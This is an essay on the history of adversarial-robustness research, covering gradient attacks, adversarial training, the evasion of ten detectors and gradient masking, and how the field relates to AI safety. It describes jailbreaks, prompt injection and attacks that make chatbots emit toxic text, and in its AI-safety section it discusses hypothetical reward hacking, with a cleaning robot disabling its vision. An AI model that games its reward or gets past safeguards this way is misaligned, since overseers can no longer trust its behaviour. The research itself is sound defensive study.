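# Adversarial robustness research: from AI safety problem to mainstream machine learning field

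## Adversarial examples, and four reasons for studying them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. In the standard illustration, which OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces, an attacker adds a faint, carefully computed pattern to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but the model labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence. Spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and chatbots have similar weaknesses.

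Interest in adversarial examples grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found them for neural networks that otherwise performed very well. Over the next few years, some of them promoted adversarial examples as a problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Part of AI safety concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Machine learning researchers studied adversarial examples on a large scale, focusing mostly on small, mathematically bounded changes to images. Whether that work helps with misalignment is disputed, and the answer depends on exactly what counts as an attack and what a defence guarantees.

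### How an attack finds its input

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a probability for each possible label. It has a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot's *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* gives the example of Google's Inception, which learned from millions of labelled images to tell cats, dogs, airplanes and boats apart.

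Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. The loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that can vary, the rate at which the loss would change if that number increased slightly. To train a classifier, a developer computes the gradient with respect to the parameters, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over many labelled images.

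An attacker can use the same machinery and vary the image instead. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, put the two problems side by side. Write θ for the parameters, x for an image and y for its correct label. Training looks for the θ that makes loss(θ, x, y) small. An attack leaves θ alone and looks for a change δ to the image that makes the loss large:

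maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in Δ

Here Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In practice, the attacker takes a picture of an airplane, computes which direction in pixel space raises the probability of "cat", and moves the picture a short way in that direction.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a simple model to explain why a small change to an image can be enough to fool a classifier. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε (epsilon), the most damaging change moves every value by the full ε, up or down depending on which direction pushes the score the wrong way. The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which is εmn for n pixel values whose weights have average size m. The shift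 therefore grows with the number of pixel values even if ε stays the same. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel. If ε is 1/32 (about 0.03) on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, the score shifts by 96m, as much as if 96 typical values changed from black to full brightness.

Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99% of attacked ones, at an ε of 0.25. (That is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.) For a neural network they used the same recipe with the gradient in place of the weights:

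δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

This is the fast gradient sign method. Against one deep network, on the ten digits, it produced an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because the effects of its changes mostly cancel out. Later attacks use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and moves the image back into Δ whenever a step leaves it.

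It is less certain how far the linear explanation holds for deep networks, and Mądry and colleagues present it as one hypothesis. They also give a simpler explanation, which is that ordinary training lowers the average loss on examples drawn from some source of data. That objective doesn't include the worst image near each example, so there was little reason to expect a classifier to get that image right. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs, changes the objective to include it.

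### Norm balls and robust accuracy

Most of the literature defines Δ with a norm, a measure of the size of a change. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The images within distance ε of the original form a norm ball, and a change that keeps the image inside the ball is called a norm-bounded perturbation.

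The most familiar limit is ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The limit therefore lets each value change by at most 8 steps on the original scale, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted this limit for its public leaderboard of defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and set ε at 0.5 for the Euclidean norm on the same images.

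Neither of these two balls contains the other. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.7, more than three times the Euclidean limit. If the attacker changes only one value, by half its range, the change stays within the Euclidean limit but exceeds the maximum-norm limit about sixteenfold. A defence against one kind of change therefore does not guarantee protection against the other.

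Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain who had worked on the subject from the start, explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that researchers set small limits on the change so that they can safely copy the original image's label to the altered one. Paying people to label every altered image would be slow and expensive. He called it a common misconception that the point is to keep the change invisible. On his account, ε should be as large as it can be without changing what the picture shows.

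Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change in Δ. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers attack each image and count how many the classifier still labels correctly. If an attack breaks 4,000 of 10,000 test images, the reported robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower it. This estimate can be too high but not too low, so a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. A certified defence provides a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the output. The proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues note is often much too low.

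### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a description of an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that every defence needs one, even a defence with no security purpose, because otherwise no experiment could properly count as evidence against it. For example, researchers can't test the claim that a classifier is robust without knowing which input changes it is supposed to resist and what the attacker knows and can do.

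In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters and so can compute its gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the parameters, but definitions vary in what other access is allowed. In some papers, the attacker can query the model and see its output probabilities. In others, the attacker sees only the final label or can't query the model at all. Even without queries, the attacker can train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and use them against the target, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

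An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker builds it only after the defence is completely specified, and that it must account for any later change to the defence. A thought experiment from OpenAI shows why this matters. Suppose a classifier that reports probabilities is modified to report only its top label. A tiny change to the image now usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. But the classifier still misclassifies every image it misclassified before, and an attacker who knows about the modification can train a smooth substitute and use it to find those images.

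The order of moves also matters a lot. Defence is hard when the defender has to commit first and the attacker can respond. If the attacker commits first, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them, and Goodfellow observes that the defender then usually wins.

### A broad definition and a narrow practice

In 2013 "adversarial example" meant an image with a tiny, often imperceptible change. Goodfellow, who coined the term, later came to prefer a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. He and his co-authors published this definition in the 2017 OpenAI post. The input doesn't have to be a slightly altered copy of a clean original. Goodfellow counted as an adversarial example a photograph he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He had deliberately looked for a setting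 that would fool the model, and his family could tell that the object was fruit. Under the wider definition, a model's output is judged against correct behaviour rather than human perception, since people also make mistakes. An input still counts as an adversarial example if the attack fails.

In practice, researchers kept using the older, narrower meaning. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017) still described an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly. A year later, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopted the broad definition, but observed that much of the recent literature used the term for a restricted, often small, perturbation of an input the model had handled correctly. The difference matters for language models because of jailbreaks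 and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, that the model follows against its user's wishes. Both are adversarial examples in the broad sense, but they need not be small modifications of a harmless input.

### Four reasons, and results that serve only one

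People study adversarial examples for at least four reasons. The first is security, where someone attacks a deployed system. The second is reliability, where a system meets unusual inputs that nobody designed. The third is basic science, the study of what networks learn. The fourth is misalignment, where a system has the wrong aims. In their guide, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues list three motives, which correspond roughly to the first three reasons and do not include misalignment. They point out that the motive determines how one should test a defence.

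Security can improve without any change to the model. For example, some attackers hide commands for a voice assistant in sound that people cannot understand. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that the device could notify its owner whenever it receives a command. This would make the owner safer, but the speech recogniser would still make the same mistakes, so it would be no more reliable and researchers would learn nothing about speech recognition.

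Reliability usually depends on how often errors occur. If a developer cuts a classifier's error rate on ordinary photographs from 1% to 0.1%, users see a tenth as many mistakes, but an attacker who needs only one mistake and can send the same image every time may be no worse off. Searching for the worst case does help reliability where failures are rare and serious. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search might find it. But robustness to small perturbations does not consistently predict how a model behaves on unusual inputs. Croce and colleagues found that their robust models tended to do better than ordinary ones on images with common corruptions, but that models trained against maximum-norm attacks were worse at flagging images of a kind not in their training data.

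Studying the classifier for 3s and 7s is basic science. Nobody has much reason to attack it, but it is useful because it shows that a model with no complicated parts can be vulnerable. Goodfellow compares such results to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Adversarial examples can likewise reveal that a model gets right answers for the wrong reasons, which is worth knowing even if it doesn't lead to a defence.

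The OpenAI post connects adversarial examples to misalignment. It describes the hard problem of AI safety as getting agents far more intelligent than people to behave as their designers intended, and argues that adversarial examples offer a way to start working on it, because even simple present-day algorithms already behave in ways nobody intended. The analogy is partial, because a misaligned model could cause trouble on an ordinary request from an honest user, without anyone choosing an input to make it fail.

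Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, come closer to the worry. They computed images that made chatbots produce toxic text their training was supposed to prevent, and they remark that if an advanced model could endanger humanity, an attack that misaligned it even once would be devastating. Their result shows that good behaviour can fail under attack, but not what aims, if any, the model has when nobody is attacking it. A model could also have perfect robust accuracy on every test image and its neighbours, and still behave badly in situations unlike any of them.

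The need for worst-case testing is a better argument for a connection than resemblance. If a misaligned model behaves well almost everywhere and badly in a few rare situations, average-case testing will probably miss the failures. Its developers need to search for the inputs on which it behaves worst for its users, and adversarial robustness researchers already do this kind of search. But image researchers had two aids that may be missing here. They could limit the search to a norm ball, and they could use the label copied from the original image to check whether the search had succeeded. When a model's aims are in doubt, the dangerous inputs could be anywhere, and a person reading the output might not recognise the failure.

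So for each episode in the field's history, the question is what, if anything, carried over to misalignment. It could be a method, such as searching for failures by gradient or training on the failures found, or a finding, such as that attacks made for one model tend to work on others. It could also be a standard of evaluation, such as the rule that a defence deserves little trust until someone who knows how it works has tried to break it. An episode can contribute one of these without the others. For example, a defence that is useless outside its norm ball may still have taught people how to test the next one. Usefulness against jailbreaks would not establish usefulness against misalignment, because a jailbreak involves an attacker and misalignment need not.

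## From the first papers to the AI safety argument, 2013–2017

### Spam filters and PDF files

Research on fooling classifiers began before the 2013 work on neural networks, and the first researchers were concerned with real attackers. *Wild Patterns*, a 2017 history of the subject by Biggio and Roli of the University of Cagliari, dates its start to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could get past a filter. Lowd and Meek took up the same problem soon afterwards. The filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights in a message. A spammer could misspell the words that counted most against the message and add words that counted in its favour. Starting with the words that had the largest weights kept the changes few and the message readable. Before 2010, researchers were already trying to counter this by training filters with more even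 weights, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

Many researchers came to think that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive attack they could think of succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suggested that the detector was robust because its nonlinear transformation was hard to invert. Biggio and Roli replied that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for this one. An attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change the file.

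Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built an attack on this idea. Their detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a PDF file and computed a score from the counts, with a positive score meaning "malicious". The attacker solves this problem:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

Here g is the detector's score, x is the list of keyword counts in the original file, x′ is the altered list, and d is the number of keywords added. The researchers let the attacker add keywords but not remove them, since removing content can corrupt a PDF file. The attacker tries to make the score as low as possible, because slightly moving the threshold could stop an attack that barely succeeds.

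The researchers set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. Adding five to ten keywords was then almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. They also tested an attacker who knew which keywords the detector counted and its type of classifier, but not its parameters. This attacker trained a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled, and did only slightly worse than one who knew the parameters.

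Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. Their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, so the attack had no gradient to follow and stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless files, the attack got past the networks far more often. The networks had looked secure because the attack was weak, an error that adaptive attacks are meant to expose.

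The motive in this line of work was security, so Biggio and colleagues wanted the distance limit, d_max, to represent the attacker's effort or costs, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning. They also demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits, where a classifier mistook an altered 3 for a 7, but only to show visually how it worked.

### An experiment on what networks learn

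*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made adversarial examples famous, but its purpose was to report two counter-intuitive properties of deep networks. One concerned the units in a network's upper layers, which researchers had been interpreting one at a time. Szegedy and his co-authors found that a random combination of units was as easy to interpret as a single unit, which suggests that individual units have no special meaning.

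The other property was the existence of adversarial examples. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the researchers looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

The researchers also required every pixel value to stay within its normal range. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation method that also estimates curvature. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to visualise what networks had learned and expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes were almost invisible.

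In one set of randomly chosen pictures, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled a dog and several other subjects "ostrich" after such changes. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, makes the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. So the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. Images made to fool one network also often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data, so the weakness couldn't be a quirk of a single training run.

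"Intriguing properties of neural networks" presents itself as a study of how networks represent what they learn. It discusses neither attackers nor dangers from AI, though people sometimes describe it as AI safety research. Gilmer and colleagues likewise see many machine learning reasons to understand what Szegedy and his co-authors found, and they treat the security motive as characteristic of more recent work, for which they cite seventy papers.

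Early readers also treated it as a scientific puzzle. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* contains the slides from a November 2014 reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. The group discussed how a network could do well on new images yet change its answer after an imperceptible alteration. The presenter suggested that the network was doing exactly what its designers had trained it to do. Even ten million training images leave large gaps in such a high-dimensional space, and training does little to constrain what the network does there. The slides don't discuss security or safety.

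The two groups discovered this kind of attack independently and at about the same time. Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, notes that the paper by Biggio and colleagues came out earlier in 2013, while his earliest written record of Szegedy's result is an email from 2012. The discoveries came from security research and basic science, not from AI safety.

### The linear explanation and its limits

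Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples were spread through the space of images like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Ordinary test images would likewise almost never be adversarial, but each would have an adversarial image close to it. Other researchers suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the explanation that followed in 2014 as sharply opposed to this developing view.

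Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear. Developers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. As the previous section explained, an attacker who changes each of n inputs by ε can shift a linear score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A comparison with random noise shows how much the attacker gains by choosing the direction. Take a small colour image with 3,072 values, weights of average size 0.01, and ε = 8/255:

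- Each change follows the sign of its weight: (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96
- Each change has a random sign: (8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

The second figure is a standard deviation, calculated for weights that all have a size of exactly 0.01. Uneven weights make it somewhat larger. Each input contributes about 0.0003 in either case, but the total grows with n when the attacker picks the signs and typically only with √n when the signs are random. The attacker's advantage is therefore about √n, or 55 here.

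If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, a shift of 0.96 lets the attacker change the label of any image that the model classified with less than about 72% confidence. A random shift of typical size can change the label only if the confidence was below about 50.4%.

The paper's experiments showed the same gap. A network trained on digits with random noise of the full size ε still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images, while a network trained on attacked images misclassified 17.9%.

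The explanation also led to the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient computation per image, whereas L-BFGS needs a long search. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε at 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, the method produced an error rate of 87.15%. It was fast enough for researchers to generate new attacks throughout training. The main benefit Goodfellow and his co-authors reported was better accuracy on ordinary images. Adding attacked images to the training data reduced one network's error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. So in 2014 they wanted to explain the phenomenon and train better classifiers.

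Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If models trained on the same task learn similar weights, then shifting an image in a direction that fools one model will tend to fool the others. As the researchers moved an image along the attack direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly and its answers stayed wrong over a wide range. This is evidence against the comparison with rational numbers, which implies tiny, scattered pockets of error.

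The researchers also made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on two simpler models, a softmax classifier, which is close to linear, and a radial basis function network, which is confident only near particular points it has learned. When the deep network and a simpler model both misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time for the softmax classifier and 54.3% of the time for the radial basis function network. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer but acknowledged that it didn't account for all the shared mistakes.

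One objection to linearity as a general explanation is that having many inputs is not enough to make a linear model vulnerable. Suppose someone doubles the width and height of every image by repeating each pixel four times. The number of inputs quadruples, but dividing each weight by four keeps the classifier's scores exactly the same. The worst shift, εmn, is also unchanged, because n is four times as large and m is a quarter as large. So the argument needs a further premise about how large the weights are compared with the scores of ordinary images, and that depends on the data and the training.

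The paper's own results suggest another objection. Adversarial training reduced the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still made of the same nearly linear parts. A network with such parts can therefore be much less vulnerable, and Goodfellow and his co-authors point out that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can in principle represent a function that resists attack. This suggests that ordinary training explains more of the vulnerability. The evidence is limited, though, because the 17.9% covers only attacks made with the fast method, and attacks that used more computation later broke networks trained this way.

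Some rival explanations did not rely on linearity. At the Carnegie Mellon reading group, David Choi suggested that the cause might be geometric. In a space with many dimensions, most of the volume of a solid region lies close to its surface. If the images with one label fill such a region, most of them will be near its boundary unless the classifier keeps the classes very far apart.

So the linear argument, although it produced an attack that worked, does not establish that linearity is the main reason deep networks are vulnerable.

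### Why researchers chose the norm ball

The 2014 paper first justified a limit, ε, on the change to each pixel by the limited precision of digital images. They often store brightness in 256 steps and discard anything finer, so a classifier should not respond to a change smaller than one step. In the panda picture, ε was 0.007, which matched the smallest step in the image format.

This reasoning can't justify the much larger ε of 0.25 used on handwritten digits. The justification there was that people could still read the digits, so the original labels remained correct. The paper compared adversarial training to active learning, in which a model asks a person to label new examples. In adversarial training, a simple rule replaces the person by copying the label of a nearby example. Testing also takes less work with this rule, because nobody has to label the attacked images.

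Copying labels is safe only if the ball contains no images of a different class, and some norms are better at ensuring this than others. Goodfellow illustrated the point in 2018 with handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4, which remained a 4, and compared this change with the smallest distance between two digits of different classes:

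| Measure of distance | Noise added to a 4 | Closest digits of different classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean norm | 4.8 | 2.83 |
| Maximum norm | 0.3 | 0.76 |

A Euclidean ball large enough to include the harmless noise would also include changes that turn a 4 into a 9. A maximum-norm ball of size 0.3 includes the noise but no digit of another class. Goodfellow adds that the best measure depends on the task. For malware, the natural choice would be to allow changes to the code that preserve what it does.

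The limit ε therefore has a different purpose from the d_max of Biggio and colleagues. Their limit describes how much an attacker is able to change an input, so a realistic one might allow large and obvious changes, while Goodfellow's describes how much a researcher can change an input and still trust the label copied from the original. Neither limit requires the smallest possible change, which Szegedy and his co-authors had looked for to measure how sensitive a network was. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, since a real attacker would make any change they could that made the wrong answer more certain.

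These differences mattered once researchers began presenting robustness inside a norm ball as security. The ball made defences easy to evaluate and results easy to compare, but nobody had derived it from how attackers behave. Goodfellow had hoped that a defence that worked inside the ball would also work outside it, but by 2018 he was disappointed.

### The argument from AI safety

The connection to AI safety came later. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out to show machine learning researchers that they could study safety with existing systems, without speculating about superintelligence. They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and set aside security as a separate concern.

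"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed five problems: avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. Adversarial examples are not on the list, but they are directly relevant to reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores how well an agent is doing, and training adjusts the agent to get higher scores. Reward hacking occurs when the agent gets a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

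Suppose the robot's reward function is a neural network trained to judge from camera images whether a room is clean. Like other image classifiers, it will probably have adversarial examples, in this case scenes that it rates as spotless although the room is dirty. Training rewards the robot for finding any scene with a high rating, so its own optimisation can discover these examples as an attacker would, even though nobody wants the system to fail. Gilmer and colleagues later described adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

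This link to misalignment is closer than a resemblance between two kinds of surprising error, because a flaw in the classifier gives the agent a wrong goal. But a robot cannot set each pixel the way someone attacking an image file can, and has to produce the misleading scene by acting in the room. It may also find easier ways to cheat, such as covering the mess with something opaque. A more robust image classifier would not prevent that, since it would correctly report that no mess was visible.

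In February 2017, the OpenAI post argued more broadly for research on adversarial examples, on the grounds that they were "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short term" and were hard enough to need a serious effort. Goodfellow, one of the post's six authors, had also worked on the 2013 and 2014 papers, which may be why people read the safety motive back into them.

The post described in the previous section linked unintended behaviour in simple systems to the problem of controlling agents far more intelligent than people. Its evidence included game-playing agents as well as image classifiers. For example, a change to the screen too subtle for a person to notice could make a Pong-playing agent move its paddle down when it should have moved up. The post ended with a call for researchers to design ways to prevent adversarial examples, to close the gap between what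 designers intend and what algorithms do.

The evidence supports the modest conclusion that good performance on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee intended behaviour on all inputs. The weakest step in the argument is inferring from this that preventing adversarial examples would help close the gap for advanced agents. "Behaviour that designers did not intend" covers two different failures. The Pong agent has the right goal, scoring points, but fails because it misreads the screen. The cleaning robot disables its vision because its reward function is wrong, even though it may perceive the room accurately. Perfect robustness to small input changes would let the Pong agent play properly but wouldn't stop the robot from disabling its vision.

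Amodei and colleagues had drawn this distinction eight months earlier. In their classification, a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A separate kind of failure occurs when the objective is right but the system makes bad decisions because its training data is poor or its model isn't expressive enough. Most adversarial examples for image classifiers belong to this second kind. To connect them to wrong objectives, the OpenAI post needed another premise, such as that the same training defect causes both or that methods developed for one also work on the other. It did not give one, and its main example of danger was a security problem in which attackers put stickers or paint on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

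A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. An advanced agent that misreads its surroundings could do harm even with the right goal, so some robustness is probably necessary for safety but not sufficient. Adversarial examples are hard to prevent because a model has to produce good outputs for every possible input, and a developer worried about rare but catastrophic behaviour has the same problem. On this view, working on adversarial examples was useful practice for preventing such behaviour, and researchers could measure their progress.

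The post gave little reason to expect quick success even at that. It named only two methods that had provided a significant defence, adversarial training and defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the probabilities produced by a first. An attacker with more computing power could easily break both.

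## Adversarial training against bounded perturbations, and the defences that failed

Early adversarial training often used images made by the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (June 2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained networks against a stronger attack that takes many steps. Their defence became the standard because it held up when other researchers tried to break it, while most defences published around the same time failed.

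### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues began with the guarantee they wanted and worked back to a training method. In the notation used earlier, with θ for the parameters and Δ for the set of changes within ε, the objective is:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that most raises the loss on one image. The rest is ordinary training, except that the developer lowers the loss on the worst version of each image instead of the original. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no image would have an allowed change that fooled the classifier, however the attacker searched. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

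Neither part has an exact solution for a deep network. The loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, and an attacker who follows the gradient uphill might stop on a low one. The researchers used projected gradient descent, which works like this for the maximum norm:

1. Start at a random point in the ball, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and keep only the sign for each pixel value.
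3. Move each pixel value by a fixed step, α, in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the image back into the ball. Any value that is now more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

For CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers set ε to 8 and α to 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value that was originally 100 may then range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient's sign is positive twice in a row, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If changes to the other pixels later turn the sign negative, the value moves back down. The fast gradient sign method can't make this correction because it computes the gradient only once.

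To train the classifier, the developer attacks each batch of images in this way and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure because it implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since real networks aren't perfectly smooth and the attack only approximates the worst case, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments.

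Mądry and colleagues also checked whether the attack was getting stuck. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that a network that resists projected gradient descent will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They did not prove this, and they acknowledge that a few isolated, much higher peaks could exist.

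The robustness a network gained depended heavily on the attack used in training. When ε was large, networks trained against the fast gradient sign method learned to handle the narrow set of images it produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on its own dangerous outputs but used a weak search to find them, the model could learn to behave well on the inputs the search found and still behave badly on others.

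### Results and costs

The table gives the networks' accuracy on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs. The strongest attack on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, while the strongest on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps.

| Training and test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 99.2% | 95.2% |
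| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training, strongest projected gradient descent | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The digit results were a large improvement over the ordinarily trained network, whose accuracy fell to 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method alone. On photographs, the attack still fooled the defended network more than half the time, and Mądry and colleagues called its robustness significant but far from satisfactory. They were still optimistic that secure networks were within reach, published their code and invited others to attack the models.

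Adversarial training made the model more robust but raised its error rate on unaltered photographs from 4.8% to 12.7%. Even without an attack, a user would see more than two and a half times as many mistakes.

Training also took much more computation. Each update of the photograph network required seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the parameters, while ordinary training needs only the last. For the digits, the attack took 40 steps per update. The networks also had to be larger, because a robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary outside a ball around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary. Small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label.

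The protection was also limited to roughly the changes used in training. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, and networks trained this way can remain vulnerable to other kinds of change.

### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They first attacked the classifier as if no detector existed, then designed an attack for each detector using full knowledge of how it worked. Where it was informative, they also tested an attacker who knew how the detector was trained but not its parameters.

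Gong and colleagues built a detector by training a second network to distinguish attacked digits from clean ones. It caught 98% of attacks that targeted only the classifier. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into a single function with eleven classes, the ten digits and "adversarial". The function was built so that it labels an image as a wrong digit only if the classifier misreads the digit and the detector fails to flag the image. They ran a standard attack on this function, with a wrong digit as the target. The attack succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

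Another detector relied on a statistical difference between clean and attacked MNIST digits. The difference came from the dataset's border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in clean images and which standard attacks changed slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

An informed attacker evaded all ten detectors. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The best detector switched off random units in the network and checked whether the answer varied. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

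Their first attack on this detector failed, and 60% of the attacked images were caught. They traced the failure to their loss function, whose values varied too widely for gradient descent to work well. With a better loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported the defence as robust, despite having full knowledge of it and designing an attack specifically for it.

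### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's errors, as in OpenAI's example of a classifier that reports only its top label. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, had the same weakness. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. Because such small changes usually leave the code the same, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a somewhat larger change can still add a one and alter the classifier's answer. Combined with adversarial training, the defence appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs.

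*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, a way to attack defences that contain a step with no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real defence to get the classifier's output, but replaces that step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the substitute rises gradually where the real encoding jumps. For defences that clean up an image before classifying it, the attacker can often use the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because the cleaned image is supposed to look like the original. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough if the attacker runs more iterations.

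This attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 30%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which did not use the encoding, achieved 47% in the same tests. The encoding had made training worse because the developers had to generate their training images with a weaker attack.

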